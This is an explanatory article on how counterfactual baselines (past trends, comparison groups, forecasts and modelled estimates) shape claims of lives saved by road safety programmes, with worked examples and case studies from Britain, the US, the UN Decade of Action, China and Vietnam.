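# Counterfactual baselines in reporting the effectiveness of safety interventions

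## Observed outcomes and counterfactual baselines

A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of how much harm would have occurred over a given period without a particular safety measure. Every claim that a measure prevented deaths or injuries depends on such an estimate, because prevented events can't be counted directly. Traffic engineers make these estimates for junctions and speed cameras, and economists for workplace inspections. Developers of self-driving cars and AI models now need them too when they report that a new system is safer than a human driver or an older model.

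Suppose a country had 1,000 road deaths in the year before a safety programme and 1,100 in the year after. The forecast for the second year had been 1,400, and the transport ministry reports that its programme saved 300 lives. Police and hospitals counted the 1,000 and the 1,100, but the 1,400 was calculated. The 300 was therefore not counted either, since it is the forecast minus the second year's deaths. A critic could reply, with equally sound arithmetic, that deaths rose by 100.

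The 1,100 deaths counted after the intervention are the observed outcome. The 1,400 deaths forecast for the same year are the counterfactual baseline. Dividing the observed outcome by the baseline gives the effect ratio, here 0.79. A ratio below 1 means less harm than expected, so the ministry could also say that its programme cut deaths by 21 per cent. Small errors in the baseline can greatly change the estimated effect. If the forecast had been 1,300, only 7 per cent lower, the estimate of lives saved would have fallen by a third, from 300 to 200, even with the same number of deaths on the roads.

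### Hauer's notation

Road safety researchers often write these quantities in the notation of Ezra Hauer's *Observational before-after studies in road safety*, a guide to carrying out and interpreting such comparisons. It has four symbols:

- π is the expected number of crashes in the after period had nobody treated the site.
- λ is the expected number of crashes in the after period with the treatment in place.
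- δ = π − λ is the reduction in expected crashes.
- θ = λ / π is the index of effectiveness, which corresponds to the effect ratio.

Lord (2021), in a set of engineering lectures titled *Before After Studies Part 1*, gives an example in which analysts would have expected 360.6 crashes without treatment (π) and estimate 295 with it (λ). Then δ is 65.6 and θ is 0.82, a reduction of 18 per cent. Lord says the analyst must predict π and estimate λ. The count of 295 is only an estimate of λ because the same conditions could have produced 280 or 310. Analysts usually assume that crash counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so a count of 295 would have a standard deviation of about 17. The prediction of π also has an error, which is often larger. Dividing by an uncertain π biases θ slightly upwards, and for small samples Lord corrects for this by dividing θ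 by 1 + Var(π)/π².

The sign of δ depends on how a study defines it, so readers comparing studies should check the definition. Song and Noyce (2018), in *Effects of Transit Signal Priority on Traffic Safety*, define it as λ − π, so a negative number means fewer crashes. The ratio θ is less ambiguous. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Effectiveness of Intersection Left- and Right-Turn Lanes* (2002), which borrows much of Hauer's notation, treats θ below 1 as a sign of benefit and above 1 as a sign of harm.

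### Exposure

Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as miles driven, hours worked or prompts answered. Suppose that driving in the invented country rose by 20 per cent between the two years. If deaths rise in proportion to driving, the 1,000 deaths in the earlier year imply an expected 1,200 in the later one. The observed 1,100 deaths then give an effect ratio of 0.92, and the programme now appears to have saved 100 lives.

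The proportional rule is an assumption, and it is often wrong for roads. The Federal Highway Administration preferred to analyse crash frequencies rather than crash rates because using rates assumes a straight-line relationship with traffic, and most earlier studies had found a curved one. Lord's lectures use an example in which crashes grow with traffic flow raised to the power 0.8. Under that rule, 20 per cent more driving raises expected deaths by only about 16 per cent, to 1,157, which reduces the ministry's estimate to 57 lives saved.

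Exposure can also fall after an intervention. In another of Lord's examples, engineers resurface a stretch of road, and crashes on wet pavement rise by a third, from 30 in the two years before to 40 in the two years after. But the number of wet days fell from 50 to 40, while traffic growth should have raised crashes by 9 per cent. The expected number of crashes is therefore 30 × 0.8 × 1.09, or about 26, and θ is 1.45 after the small-sample correction. The adjusted estimate is thus an increase of 45 per cent, compared with a third in the unadjusted comparison. However, with so few crashes, the standard deviation of θ is about 0.38, so the new surface may have had no effect.

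### Why nobody can observe the baseline

The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment on a unit as the difference between the unit's response under the treatment and its response under the alternative. The unit may be a person, a junction or a country. Once it has received the treatment, its response under the alternative over the same period can't be observed. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and better record-keeping would not solve it. In his example, a pupil spends a year on a new arithmetic course. A test at the end can measure only how the pupil did on that course, not how the same pupil would have done that year on the standard one.

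People still learn about causes. Someone who flicks a light switch is confident that the lamp would otherwise have stayed dark, because lamps are stable and one flick of the switch doesn't affect the next. Holland points out that this confidence rests on assumptions about lamps, and that it would be weaker if the lamp had been flickering all evening. A country's roads are more like the flickering lamp, because the number of crashes changes even without an intervention.

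Holland also insists that an effect is always relative to some alternative, but people who report safety gains tend to leave that alternative vague. "Without the programme" could mean that the country kept its existing speed patrols, or that it did nothing. If the forecast of 1,400 deaths assumed that the patrols would end, then the programme and the patrols together saved the 300 lives.

### Three substitutes

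Analysts cannot observe the true baseline, so they substitute something they can observe or calculate, usually the unit's own past, a comparison group or a projection.

The easiest baseline to obtain is the unit's own past. An analyst who uses it assumes that nothing else relevant changed. In lectures, Lord uses the example of Ontario's campaign against drunk driving, Reduce Impaired Driving Everywhere. One police district had 173 alcohol-related crashes in the year before the campaign and 144 in the year after. The drop of 29 has a standard deviation of about 18 from chance variation alone. Lord calls this a naive study and warns that traffic, weather, vehicles, driver behaviour, people's readiness to report a crash and other safety programmes may all have changed between the two years. Authorities also tend to treat places after an unusually bad year, and such places tend to improve anyway,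 an effect known as regression to the mean.

A comparison group consists of untreated sites, firms, people or models whose outcomes stand in for the counterfactual. The analyst applies the group's proportional change to the treated unit. Suppose road deaths rose 30 per cent, from 500 to 650, in a neighbouring country without the programme. If the first country had 1,000 deaths before the programme, its baseline is 1,300. This assumes that, without the programme, deaths in both countries would have changed in the same proportion, which requires that the same outside influences acted on both and had the same effect. The treatment must also not affect the comparison group. If drivers avoid a treated road by switching to the comparison road, some crashes move there too.

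The assumption is easiest to defend when treatment is assigned at random, because random assignment does not systematically favour either group. Hauer notes that road authorities almost never pick sites at random, and *Double-Robust Estimation in Difference-in-Differences with an Application to Traffic Safety Evaluation* (2019), a statistical paper on rumble strips, points to ethical and practical obstacles to experiments on public roads. A national law that applies to the whole population leaves no untreated group, a problem Carnis discusses in *Evaluation of road safety policies and counterfactual approach* with French speed enforcement in mind.

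A projection extends past data, or a supposed law of development, into the period after the intervention. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) use a seat belt law as an example. If the law had an effect, the level or slope of the series of observations should change when the law took effect. The analyst assumes that the old pattern would otherwise have continued. Carnis adds that many projections are possible from the same past, and that analysts choose among them by how well each model fits the data they already have. A model that fits the past well may still predict poorly for a period that contains a pandemic lockdown or an energy crisis.

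All of these baselines can sit beside the same 1,100 deaths:

| Baseline for the invented country | Deaths expected | Lives saved | Effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous year | 1,000 | −100 | 1.10 |
| Previous year, scaled to 20 per cent more driving | 1,200 | 100 | 0.92 |
| Neighbouring country's change | 1,300 | 200 | 0.85 |
| Forecast | 1,400 | 300 | 0.79 |

Real evaluations show the same spread in results across baselines. Song and Noyce studied 13 street sections in Portland, Oregon, where the city adjusted traffic lights in 2002 to give buses longer or earlier greens. Crashes with a death or injury on those streets fell from 788 in 1995 to 628 in 2010, an apparent improvement. However, these crashes had been falling steadily before 2002 and then levelled out, so by 2010 they were well above a projection of the earlier trend, and the change in slope was statistically significant.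 The decline also faltered on similar Portland streets without the new signals. When Song and Noyce used those streets as the comparison group, the difference in slope shrank by almost half and was no longer significant. The comparison group is the more believable baseline here because crashes on the two sets of streets had followed similar trends before 2002, but it includes only ten distinct street sections.

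### Measures that work and look useless

The Portland projection would have led a careless reader to blame the signals for a change that largely also occurred on streets without them. Critics of safety measures make this kind of mistake as easily as ministries make the opposite one. Deaths can rise even when a measure works, because traffic or some other danger has grown. The Federal Highway Administration allows for this by counting an improved junction as a success if its crashes either fall faster or rise more slowly than those at the comparison junction. In the invented country, a newspaper could accurately report "deaths up 10 per cent despite safety drive" without showing whether the drive helped.

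A precaution against a rare event is even harder to judge, because success means that nothing happens. Suppose a chemical plant fits a second relief valve to a storage tank. Such tanks rupture about once in twenty years without the extra valve and once in a hundred years with it. After five years without a rupture, the finance director asks why the company paid for the valve. The chance of going five years without a rupture was 95 per cent with the valve and would have been 77 per cent without it. The record is therefore weak evidence both for the finance director's doubts and for an engineer's claim that the valve succeeded.

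A record without ruptures is stronger evidence when it covers more tanks or more years. If the company has twenty such tanks and fits the valve to all of them, five years amount to a hundred tank-years. The chance of no rupture is then about 37 per cent with the valves and under 1 per cent without them, so a clean record is strong evidence that the valves work, provided the assumed rupture rate without them is right. That rate is also a counterfactual baseline, and it has to come from other tanks or older records.

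When a precaution lapses, it is sometimes possible to see what it had been preventing. In *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, a review of British evidence, Allsop (2010) reports that speeds and speeding increased at various sites where cameras were visibly out of action. A resident who saw orderly traffic at such a site while the camera still worked might reasonably have thought the camera pointless. The evidence is limited to speeds at particular sites and does not cover crashes, but it bears directly on how drivers behave without a working camera.

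### Questions to ask of a claim

An intervention's measured effect can depend heavily on which outcomes are counted. The Federal Highway Administration found that, at junctions where American states added left-turn lanes, only about 11 per cent of earlier crashes were of a type related to the project. A lane that halved those crashes would cut the junction's total by 5 or 6 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Counts also depend on reporting. Police hear of nearly all fatal crashes but, by the agency's estimates, of between 50 and 90 per cent of those with injuries, so a programme that puts more officers on the road may raise the count of injuries only because police find more of them.

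Readers cannot check a percentage reduction without a stated baseline. Comparing the same outcome with last year and with the forecast can give changes of opposite sign, as it does for the invented ministry.

It matters who chose the baseline, because the ministry gains from a high one and its critics from a low one. Carnis notes that the politics around a measure can also limit evaluators outside both camps, by restricting their access to data and the periods and places they compare.

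A baseline is more credible if the ministry chose it before knowing the result. Once the figure of 1,100 is public, choosing between last year's deaths and the forecast also means choosing how effective the programme appears. A forecast dated before the programme offers some protection, though a ministry with several old forecasts can still pick the highest. The Federal Highway Administration instead used three methods to build the baseline for its junctions and published the results of each.

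## Baselines projected from past trends

Projected baselines extend a past trend or use a forecast. They suit national laws and worldwide campaigns because they need no comparison group. However, the analyst has to choose which past years to use, what curve to fit to them and how much exposure to expect, and each choice can change the number of lives a programme appears to save.

### The start year and the curve

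Suppose a country had 800 road deaths in year 0 and 1,000 in year 10, when it launched a safety programme. In year 20 it counts 1,150. Deaths rose by 200, or 25 per cent, in the decade before the programme. An analyst who assumes they would have kept rising by 200 a decade expects 1,200 deaths in year 20, while one who assumes they would have kept rising by 25 per cent a decade expects 1,250.

But most of the increase came after year 5. Projecting from the last five years alone gives 1,300 by year 20 with a straight line and 1,384 with constant percentage growth.

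| Baseline for year 20 | Deaths expected | Lives saved | Effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 10, straight line | 1,200 | 50 | 0.96 |
| Years 0 to 10, constant percentage growth | 1,250 | 100 | 0.92 |
| Years 5 to 10, straight line | 1,300 | 150 | 0.88 |
| Years 5 to 10, constant percentage growth | 1,384 | 234 | 0.83 |
| A forecast of 1,100 | 1,100 | −50 | 1.05 |

The choice of curve matters little at first. The two projections based on the last five years of data differ by three deaths in year 11, but by 84 in year 20. If deaths rose steadily from 1,000 to 1,150 over the decade, the programme would be credited with saving 275 lives when measured against the lowest of the four trend lines, and nearly 1,200 when measured against the highest.

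A late start year can be reasonable. If cheap motorcycles reached the country in year 5, the growth after that is probably the better guide to what would have happened without the intervention. But the growth in those five years may have been a burst that was about to end, and three data points are too few to tell.

Researchers who forecast real road deaths face the same choices. In *Estimating global road fatalities*, Jacobs, Aeron-Thomas and Astrop (2000) warn that growth rates are sensitive to the period and method chosen. They fitted straight lines to most of their data and curves where the pattern was strongly non-linear. For countries without a usable series, they generally applied the most conservative equation from the same region, except in Latin America and in central and eastern Europe, where it would have produced falls in deaths that they considered unrealistic. These exceptions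 may have been sensible, but another team could have decided differently.

The example of Japan shows how wrong a projection from past trends can be. Road deaths there grew by 80 per cent in the 1960s, fell by almost half over the next decade after heavy investment in safety, and began rising again in the early 1980s. A projection made in 1970 would have been far too high, and one made in 1980 too low.

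Long projections are still common. In *Lives Saved in Low- and Middle-Income Countries by Road Safety Initiatives*, Hendrie, Lyle and Cameron (2021) extended the 2010–2016 trend in national road deaths in a straight line to 2030. This was one input to their estimate of the total lives saved by programmes funded by Bloomberg Philanthropies.

### Forecasting exposure

An analyst can also forecast the amount of driving and multiply it by an expected death rate, instead of extending the trend in deaths directly. Suppose the invented country's death rate per kilometre was falling by 2 per cent a year before the programme. If that decline continues and traffic grows by 50 per cent between years 10 and 20, the baseline is 1,000 × 1.5 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 1,226 deaths. If traffic grows by only 30 per cent, the baseline is about 1,062, and the 1,150 observed deaths suggest that the programme did harm.

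*How many road deaths is too many?* (Wallbank, Helman and But, 2021) says that reliable casualty forecasts need an estimate of exposure growth both with and without the intervention. It adds that traffic data are hard to obtain for some countries, so analysts may use population instead. Population is a weak substitute where vehicle ownership is growing much faster.

By year 20 the analyst can replace the traffic forecast with the traffic actually recorded. This removes one source of error, but it can create another if the programme changed how much people drove. For example, if the programme included a fuel tax that cut driving by 10 per cent, a baseline that uses the lower traffic figure leaves out the deaths that the tax prevented by reducing driving.

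### The UN Decade of Action for Road Safety

The United Nations General Assembly declared 2011–2020 the Decade of Action for Road Safety. According to the United Nations' *Global Plan for the Decade of Action for Road Safety 2011-2020*, the goal was to "stabilize and then reduce the forecast level of road traffic fatalities" by 2020. The plan gives no forecast for 2020. It includes a figure of 2.4 million deaths a year if governments do not act, but does not give a date for it.

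*Saving Millions of Lives*, a World Health Organization brochure on the Decade of Action for Road Safety, predicted about 1.9 million road deaths a year by 2020 if no action was taken. Its chart shows one line rising towards that figure and another falling, with the area between them marked as "5 million lives saved". Both numbers had already appeared in a 2009 report by the Commission for Global Road Safety, which called for a Decade of Action. According to Kyiv Post, the Commission claimed that spending $300 million could save 5 million lives. The forecast is more credible for having been made before the Decade began, but it came from a body that was campaigning for the programme.

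Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces the 5 million. If deaths would have risen in a straight line from 1.3 million in 2010 to 1.9 million in 2020, but instead fell to 950,000, the yearly differences add up to about 5.2 million. If deaths had stayed at 1.3 million, the total would still be 3.3 million. Two-thirds of the lives the Decade promised to save could therefore have been counted as saved without any fall in deaths.

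WHO's *Global status report on road safety 2023* estimates that annual road deaths fell from 1.25 million in 2010 to 1.19 million in 2021, a drop of about 60,000, or 5 per cent. Measured against the forecast of 1.9 million deaths for 2020, the 2021 figure implies 710,000 lives saved in a single year, an effect ratio of 0.63. Neither comparison accounts for the pandemic's disruption of traffic in 2020 and 2021.

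Both of the status report's figures come from the same edition, because WHO revises its estimates for earlier years. Hendrie and colleagues cite an older set of WHO estimates, in which deaths rose from 1.15 million in 2000 to 1.35 million in 2016. Comparing that 1.35 million with the newer 1.19 million would show a fall of 12 per cent in five years, but some of the fall could be due to the revision. The forecast has a similar problem, because it started from about 1.3 million deaths, while the 2023 report gives 1.25 million for 2010. Applying the forecast's growth of 46 per cent to the newer figure gives 1.83 million for 2020, which reduces the saving from 710,000 to about 640,000.

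Other forecasts for 2020 would have given very different results. Jacobs and colleagues suggested between 1 million and 1.3 million deaths. In 2004 WHO expected 2.3 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WHO Forecasts Global Surge in Traffic Deaths, Disability*. After the Decade had begun, Moyer et al. (2017) used the International Futures computer model to forecast nearly 1.5 million.

| Forecast for 2020 | Deaths expected | Lives saved in one year, if 1.19 million died |
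|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2000 | 1.0 to 1.3 million | −190,000 to 110,000 |
| WHO, 2004 | 2.3 million | 1,110,000 |
| Commission for Global Road Safety, 2009 | 1.9 million | 710,000 |
| Moyer et al, 2017 | nearly 1.5 million | about 300,000 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the forecasters started from different estimates of current deaths. Jacobs and colleagues began with police records and put deaths in 1999 at no more than 880,000, while WHO used death registrations and health data and had estimated 1.17 million for 1998. The low forecast by Jacobs and colleagues partly reflects their lower starting count. Even so, an organisation free to choose among these forecasts could report anything from harm to more than a million lives saved.

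### What counted as success

Under the UN's literal wording, any total below the forecast 1.9 million deaths would have counted as a reduction. Deaths could have risen by half a million from the start of the campaign, to 1.8 million, and the campaign could still have claimed 100,000 lives saved that year.

Organisations interpret the Decade of Action's goal for road deaths differently. The World Bank's *Road Safety* (2011) describes it as halving the forecast, from 1.9 million deaths to under 1 million. WHO's *An evaluation of the Decade of Action for Road Safety 2011-2020* (2020) describes it as halving the predicted increase, which would allow 1.6 million deaths in 2020 if deaths were going to rise from 1.3 million to 1.9 million. The Global Alliance of NGOs for Road Safety's *Decade of Action for Road Safety 2011-2020* quotes the official goal without the words "the forecast level of".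 Under that wording, actual deaths had to level off and fall. An estimate of 1.19 million deaths misses the World Bank's target, easily meets the evaluation's, and narrowly meets the NGOs'.

In 2015 the UN added a target to its Sustainable Development Goals to halve the actual number of deaths by 2020, from 1.25 million to about 625,000. The world fell far short of this target. WHO's evaluators say the two targets confused countries. Using data up to 2016, they judged that the Decade's goal of stabilising deaths was on track except in low-income countries. The experts they interviewed gave the Decade an average score of 5 out of 10, although one called the number of lives saved relative to the projection "quite significant".

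A percentage cut can look much larger when it is measured against a forecast. PIARC's *The UN Decade of Action and Global Plan*, part of a road safety manual, reports that Africa's regional plan aimed to halve the road deaths forecast for 2020. Governments were to stabilise deaths at 320,000 a year and then reduce them to 270,000, so the 50 per cent cut was a fall of about 16 per cent from the stabilised level. For 2021–2030, the UN dropped the forecast from its wording and set a target of reducing deaths and injuries by at least half.

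### The case for a forecast-based goal

Countries with rapidly growing vehicle fleets can reasonably object to targets based on past deaths. If a country's fleet doubles from 1 million to 2 million vehicles in ten years while annual deaths stay at 1,000, deaths per vehicle fall by half, but a baseline of past annual deaths shows no improvement.

Kopits and Cropper point out in *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth* that the growth in vehicles that comes with economic development usually brings more road accidents. They modelled deaths per person as vehicles per person multiplied by deaths per vehicle. As a country gets richer, vehicles per person rise at a slowing rate, and deaths per vehicle eventually fall fast enough to bring deaths per person down. Resources for the Future's summary of the work, *Traffic Death Around the World*, puts this turning point at an income of about $8,600 per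 person in 1985 dollars, roughly the level of most European countries in the early 1970s.

The model projected from this pattern that over about twenty years road deaths would rise by 147 per cent in India and 92 per cent in China, and fall by 28 per cent in high-income countries. A target that ignored these differences would have been much harder for India to meet than for Sweden. The 2023 status report lends the argument some support by showing that the world's vehicle fleet grew substantially while deaths fell slightly.

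The defence works only if the forecast estimates what would have happened without the programme. Deaths per vehicle usually fall as countries get richer, so the invented country with the doubled fleet can't credit its programme with the whole improvement. The historical pattern also includes the results of earlier safety work, because rich countries introduced speed limits and seat belt laws while their death rates were falling. Projecting from that history means assuming that poorer countries will make similar progress, so "without action" is a misleading name for the projection.

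To use the forecast fairly, evaluators would publish its assumptions about the number of vehicles and the risk per vehicle, then compare both with what happened. The programme plausibly helped if the fleet grew as expected and risk fell faster than forecast, but the supposed saving may be only a forecasting error if the fleet grew more slowly than expected.

### Peltzman and US vehicle standards

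Projected baselines can also make a measure look useless. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman examined the US safety standards imposed on new cars in the late 1960s, which required equipment such as seat belts and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies had implied that deaths would be about 20 per cent higher without the equipment. Peltzman suspected that better-protected drivers would take more risks, so he looked for the effect in national death figures.

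His main procedure had three steps:

1. He used annual data from 1947 to 1965, before the standards, to fit an equation for the road death rate. Its explanatory variables were the cost of having an accident, income, alcohol consumption, driving speed, the share of young people in the population and a time trend.
2. He put the values of these variables for 1966 to 1972 into the equation, which gave the death rate to expect without regulation.
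3. He compared the expected rate with the observed one.

Actual death rates were close to those projected from past trends, and Peltzman concluded that drivers' responses had almost completely offset the benefit of car safety regulation. His time-series results suggested that fewer vehicle occupants but more pedestrians had died, as he expected if protected drivers became less careful.

The conclusion depends heavily on the projection. About 55,000 people died on US roads in 1972. If the same number would have died without the standards, the standards saved nobody, but if 10 per cent more would have died, they saved about 5,500 people that year.

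An error of that size is easy to make when estimating six effects and a constant from nineteen yearly observations, as Peltzman did. The death rate per mile had also changed direction, falling for most of the 1950s and rising in the early 1960s. An analyst who extended the longer decline would expect low death rates after 1965 and conclude that the standards saved few lives, while one who extended the recent rise would conclude that they saved many. Peltzman's other variables were supposed to account for such changes, but with so few observations it is hard to separate the effect of more young drivers from that of a time trend.

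John Graham and Steven Garber found in *Evaluating the Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1984) that Peltzman's result depended on the variables in his equation and the mathematical form that linked them. Other reasonable choices implied that the standards had saved lives. This undermines the claim that riskier driving cancelled the whole benefit of the standards, though it does not rule out riskier driving. Historians of workplace safety face a similar problem, because US workplace deaths were already declining before federal regulation began in 1970.

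### Interrupted time series and the British seat belt law

Better studies use an interrupted time series, which takes many observations before and after an intervention with a known date and looks for a change in level or slope at that date. *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States* (Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan, 1988) applied this design to monthly US crash deaths from January 1976 to June 1986. Monthly data help because an abrupt change at the date of the intervention is harder to explain by slow developments such as rising incomes.

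On 31 January 1983, Britain made seat belts compulsory for people in the front seats of cars and light vans. Harvey and Durbin (1986), in *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, analysed monthly casualties among several groups of road users. They used a structural time series model, which splits a series into parts that a reader can interpret. A simple version is:

log(casualties) = trend + season + effects of traffic and petrol prices + λ × law + random variation

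The variable "law" is 0 in the months before the change and 1 afterwards, so λ (lambda) measures the shift that coincided with the change. If λ were −0.25, the effect ratio would be e to the power −0.25, or 0.78, a reduction of 22 per cent. With a standard error of 0.05, the 95 per cent interval would be a reduction of 14 to 29 per cent.

The level and slope of the trend in such a model can drift from month to month, so the trend need not be a straight line. The model estimates the amount of drift from the data, and the interval around λ is wider if the trend has drifted a lot in the past. Harvey and Durbin compared this method with the standard one, which uses ARIMA models. Those usually remove the trend and seasonal pattern by subtracting earlier values from later ones, so the analyst never sees the two separately.

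The size of the change is visible without a model. R Documentation's *UKDriverDeaths* describes public data that include the monthly number of British car drivers killed or seriously injured from 1969 to 1984. The total was about 18,000 from February to December 1982 and about 14,000 in the same months of 1983, under the new law, a fall of 22 per cent.

*Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year With Seat-Belt Legislation*, a separate study, used monthly figures from 1979 onwards and allowed for trend, season and traffic. It also found clear reductions in casualties among drivers and front-seat passengers.

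The British data are also relevant to Peltzman's theory. The law did not protect pedestrians or cyclists, so casualties in those groups should have risen if belted drivers became more reckless. *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Use in Great Britain* reports that changes among other road users were within normal seasonal and annual fluctuations. This is evidence against a large offset, although a small one could be hidden in those fluctuations.

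### Testing a projection on earlier years

Analysts can test a projection method on data from before the intervention. They choose a date in that period, project from the data up to that date, and compare the projection with what happened between then and the intervention. Since the intervention had not yet begun, any difference is the method's error. Repeating this for many dates shows how large an error to expect.

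A crude way to project British driver casualties is to assume that the total from February to December will equal the total for the same months of the previous year. Between 1970 and 1982 this method would have made thirteen predictions. The largest error was for 1975, in the aftermath of the oil crisis, when casualties were 11 per cent below the projection. Most of the other errors were under 6 per cent. In 1983 casualties were 22 per cent below the projection, twice the largest earlier error. If the thirteen errors are representative of chance variation, a rough 95 per cent interval for the 1983 reduction runs from about 10 to 34 per cent.

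Projection does much worse for the invented country at the start of this section. An analyst in year 5, with only the figures of 800 and 850, would have projected about 900 deaths for year 10 with either curve, but the country recorded 1,000. An error of 100 deaths over five years makes it hard to believe an estimate of 50 or 100 lives saved over ten.

The test needs to cover the same length of time as the claim, because a method that predicts next year's deaths well may do very badly ten years ahead. The test is also supposed to limit analysts' freedom to choose a model, but they regain that freedom if they try twenty models and report the one with the smallest past errors, unless they check that model on years they have not yet used.

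Leon Robertson, who reanalysed the data in 1977, reported that Peltzman's equation failed to predict death rates from before regulation. Its projections for the years after 1965 therefore deserved little confidence.

Campaigners could have checked the UN's forecasts in a similar way before the Decade began. WHO's 2004 forecast implied that annual deaths would rise from 1.2 million in 2002 to 2.3 million in 2020. Linear growth would have meant about 1.7 million deaths in 2010, and constant percentage growth about 1.6 million. WHO later estimated 1.24 million for that year. The forecast was therefore at least 350,000 deaths too high for 2010, before the Decade had started, and using it as the baseline would have credited the Decade with preventing those deaths too.

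## Lives saved calculated from a model

Analysts can estimate lives saved without counting deaths after the intervention. They multiply the number of people at risk by the share that a measure newly covers, an effect found in other studies, and the number of years they expect it to last. The product is called modelled lives saved. They assume the effect ratio at the start, whereas analysts who use a projected baseline calculate it from an observed count.

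### The calculation

Suppose a country has 5 million motorcyclists who never wear helmets, and 1 in 5,000 of them dies in a crash each year. The government then makes helmets compulsory. An analyst could estimate the lives saved in four steps:

1. Without the law, 5,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 1,000 riders would die each year.
2. After the law, 30 per cent of riders wear helmets. Without helmets, these riders would account for 300 of the deaths.
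3. Studies from other countries suggest that a helmet cuts the risk of death by 40 per cent, which means 120 lives saved a year.
4. The analyst assumes that the effect will last ten years, for a total of 1,200 lives.

The assumed effect ratio for all riders is 880 / 1,000, or 0.88. None of the steps uses a count of deaths after the law. If deaths among riders actually rose to 1,300 a year, the estimate would still be 1,200 lives saved. If the analyst updated the first step with the new figure, the estimate would rise to 1,560. This increase would be right if more people had taken up riding, but wrong if deaths had risen because riders were buying useless helmets.

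The calculation multiplies its inputs together, so a 10 per cent error in any one of them changes the total by 10 per cent. The input with the widest plausible range therefore contributes the most uncertainty to the total.

| Input | Plausible range | Lives saved, other inputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year without the law | 900 to 1,200 | 1,080 to 1,440 |
| Share of riders newly wearing helmets | 20 to 40 per cent | 800 to 1,600 |
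| Reduction in risk from a helmet | 30 to 45 per cent | 900 to 1,350 |
| Years the effect lasts | 2 to 20 | 240 to 2,400 |

The number of years is the most uncertain input, because it depends on how long the police enforce the law and on when the government would have passed a similar one anyway. The estimate is 108 lives saved with every input at the low end of its range and 4,320 with every input at the high end.

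### The Bloomberg road safety programme

Hendrie and colleagues used this kind of calculation to evaluate road safety work funded by Bloomberg Philanthropies in low- and middle-income countries between 2007 and 2018. They estimated that the work would save 311,758 lives by 2030. At a cost of $259 million, that is $831 per life.

| Type of work | Lives saved by 2018 | Projected for 2019–2030 | Total |
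|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to national laws | 78,612 | 155,845 | 234,458 |
| Publicity campaigns and policing | 9,093 | 31,826 | 40,919 |
| Public transport and urban planning | 8,156 | 19,206 | 27,363 |
| Safer roads | 1,287 | 7,731 | 9,018 |
| All work | 97,148 | 214,608 | 311,758 |

National laws account for 75 per cent of the total lives saved, and more than two-thirds of the total comes from years after the evaluation ended. The projection adds nearly 18,000 lives a year, so extending it to 2035 at the same rate would have added about 90,000.

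For the laws, Hendrie and colleagues started from WHO's estimates of road deaths in 2000, 2010, 2015 and 2016. They interpolated linearly between those years and extended the 2010–2016 trend to 2030. They multiplied the deaths by the change in the risky behaviour and by the law's effectiveness, which they reduced where enforcement was weak.

Their formula requires the number of deaths that would have occurred without the law, but the WHO estimates for 2015 and 2016 describe countries where most of these laws were already in force. The calculation would therefore show fewer lives saved by a law that worked than by one that failed, because the projected trend would be lower if deaths had fallen than if they had kept rising.

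For campaigns and policing, they used observers' records of how many people were speeding, drink-driving or going without belts and helmets. They converted these into the share of deaths attributable to the behaviour:

attributable share = P(RR − 1) / [P(RR − 1) + 1]

P is the proportion of people who take the risk, and RR is their risk of dying relative to everyone else's. If 10 per cent of drivers are drunk and drunk drivers are five times as likely to die, drink-driving accounts for 0.4 / 1.4, or 29 per cent, of deaths. If a campaign halves the proportion of drunk drivers, its share of deaths falls to 17 per cent. Multiplying the difference of 12 percentage points by annual deaths gives the lives saved each year. Observers measured the behaviour, but Hendrie and colleagues acknowledge that other safety work may have caused some of the change in it.

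They compared the programme with the "status quo" or a "do nothing" option, so they credited it with the full effect of each law from the year the law changed until 2030. This assumes that no government would have passed a similar law before 2030 without Bloomberg's money.

Some of their other assumptions probably made the total too low. They did not allow for growing traffic, and they left out laws passed after December 2018. However, the death data were of low or very low quality for seven of the countries, including China, India and Vietnam, so the total is precise to far fewer than the six digits given.

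### Checking the model against deaths in China and Vietnam

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities reviewed the evaluation for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was considering funding road safety. Its report, *Road safety: Landscape of the problem and routes to effective policy advocacy*, concentrates on China and Vietnam, where new laws accounted for about half of the lives in Bloomberg's total. The reviewers checked death records for signs of the modelled effects.

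In 2011 China raised its penalties for drink-driving and made driving above a certain alcohol limit a crime. In the model, this change saved about 78,000 lives. Rethink Priorities compared six sources of data on Chinese roads, three of which showed an improvement after 2011. The source it trusted most was a national disease surveillance system that covered about 73 million people and tried to account for every death among them. In those data, road deaths per person generally rose until 2011, then fell by 3 per cent in each of the next two years.

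The timing of the fall is consistent with an effect of the law, but the reviewers could not link the fall to less drink-driving. Police figures for alcohol-related deaths fell until about 2010 and then levelled out. This could mean that the law had no effect, or that officers became more willing to record alcohol as the cause once the government had drawn attention to it. China was also investing heavily in transport, passengers were moving from buses to trains, and emergency care was getting faster. Any of these changes could have contributed to the fall.

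Vietnam required helmets on all roads from December 2007 and raised its penalties for drink-driving in 2011. The available sources disagree about what happened next:

| Source of data on Vietnamese road deaths | After the 2007 helmet law | After the 2011 drink-driving law |
|---|---|---|
| Global Burden of Disease, an international modelling study | No improvement | Fall of about 3 per cent |
| WHO estimates | No improvement | No improvement |
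| National Traffic Safety Committee, from police reports | Fall of about 12 per cent | Fall of about 16 per cent |
| Ministry of Health | Fall of about 19 per cent | Fall of about 3 per cent |

Rethink Priorities considered the Ministry of Health's figures the best available, though it thought the 19 per cent fall was partly a return from an unusually high count in 2007. Other evidence also supports the helmet law. According to the AIP Foundation, a charity that campaigned for the law, helmet use among adults on motorcycles rose from 6 per cent in 2007 to 96 per cent in 2008. A statistical study that allowed for economic development found that helmet laws reduced deaths by 8.5 to 14 per cent a year. It found no significant effect from drink-driving laws, possibly because it dated them from 1995, when enforcement was poor. The evidence is therefore stronger for the helmet law, yet the model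 attributes about 53,000 lives saved to the drink-driving law and only 28,000 to the helmet law.

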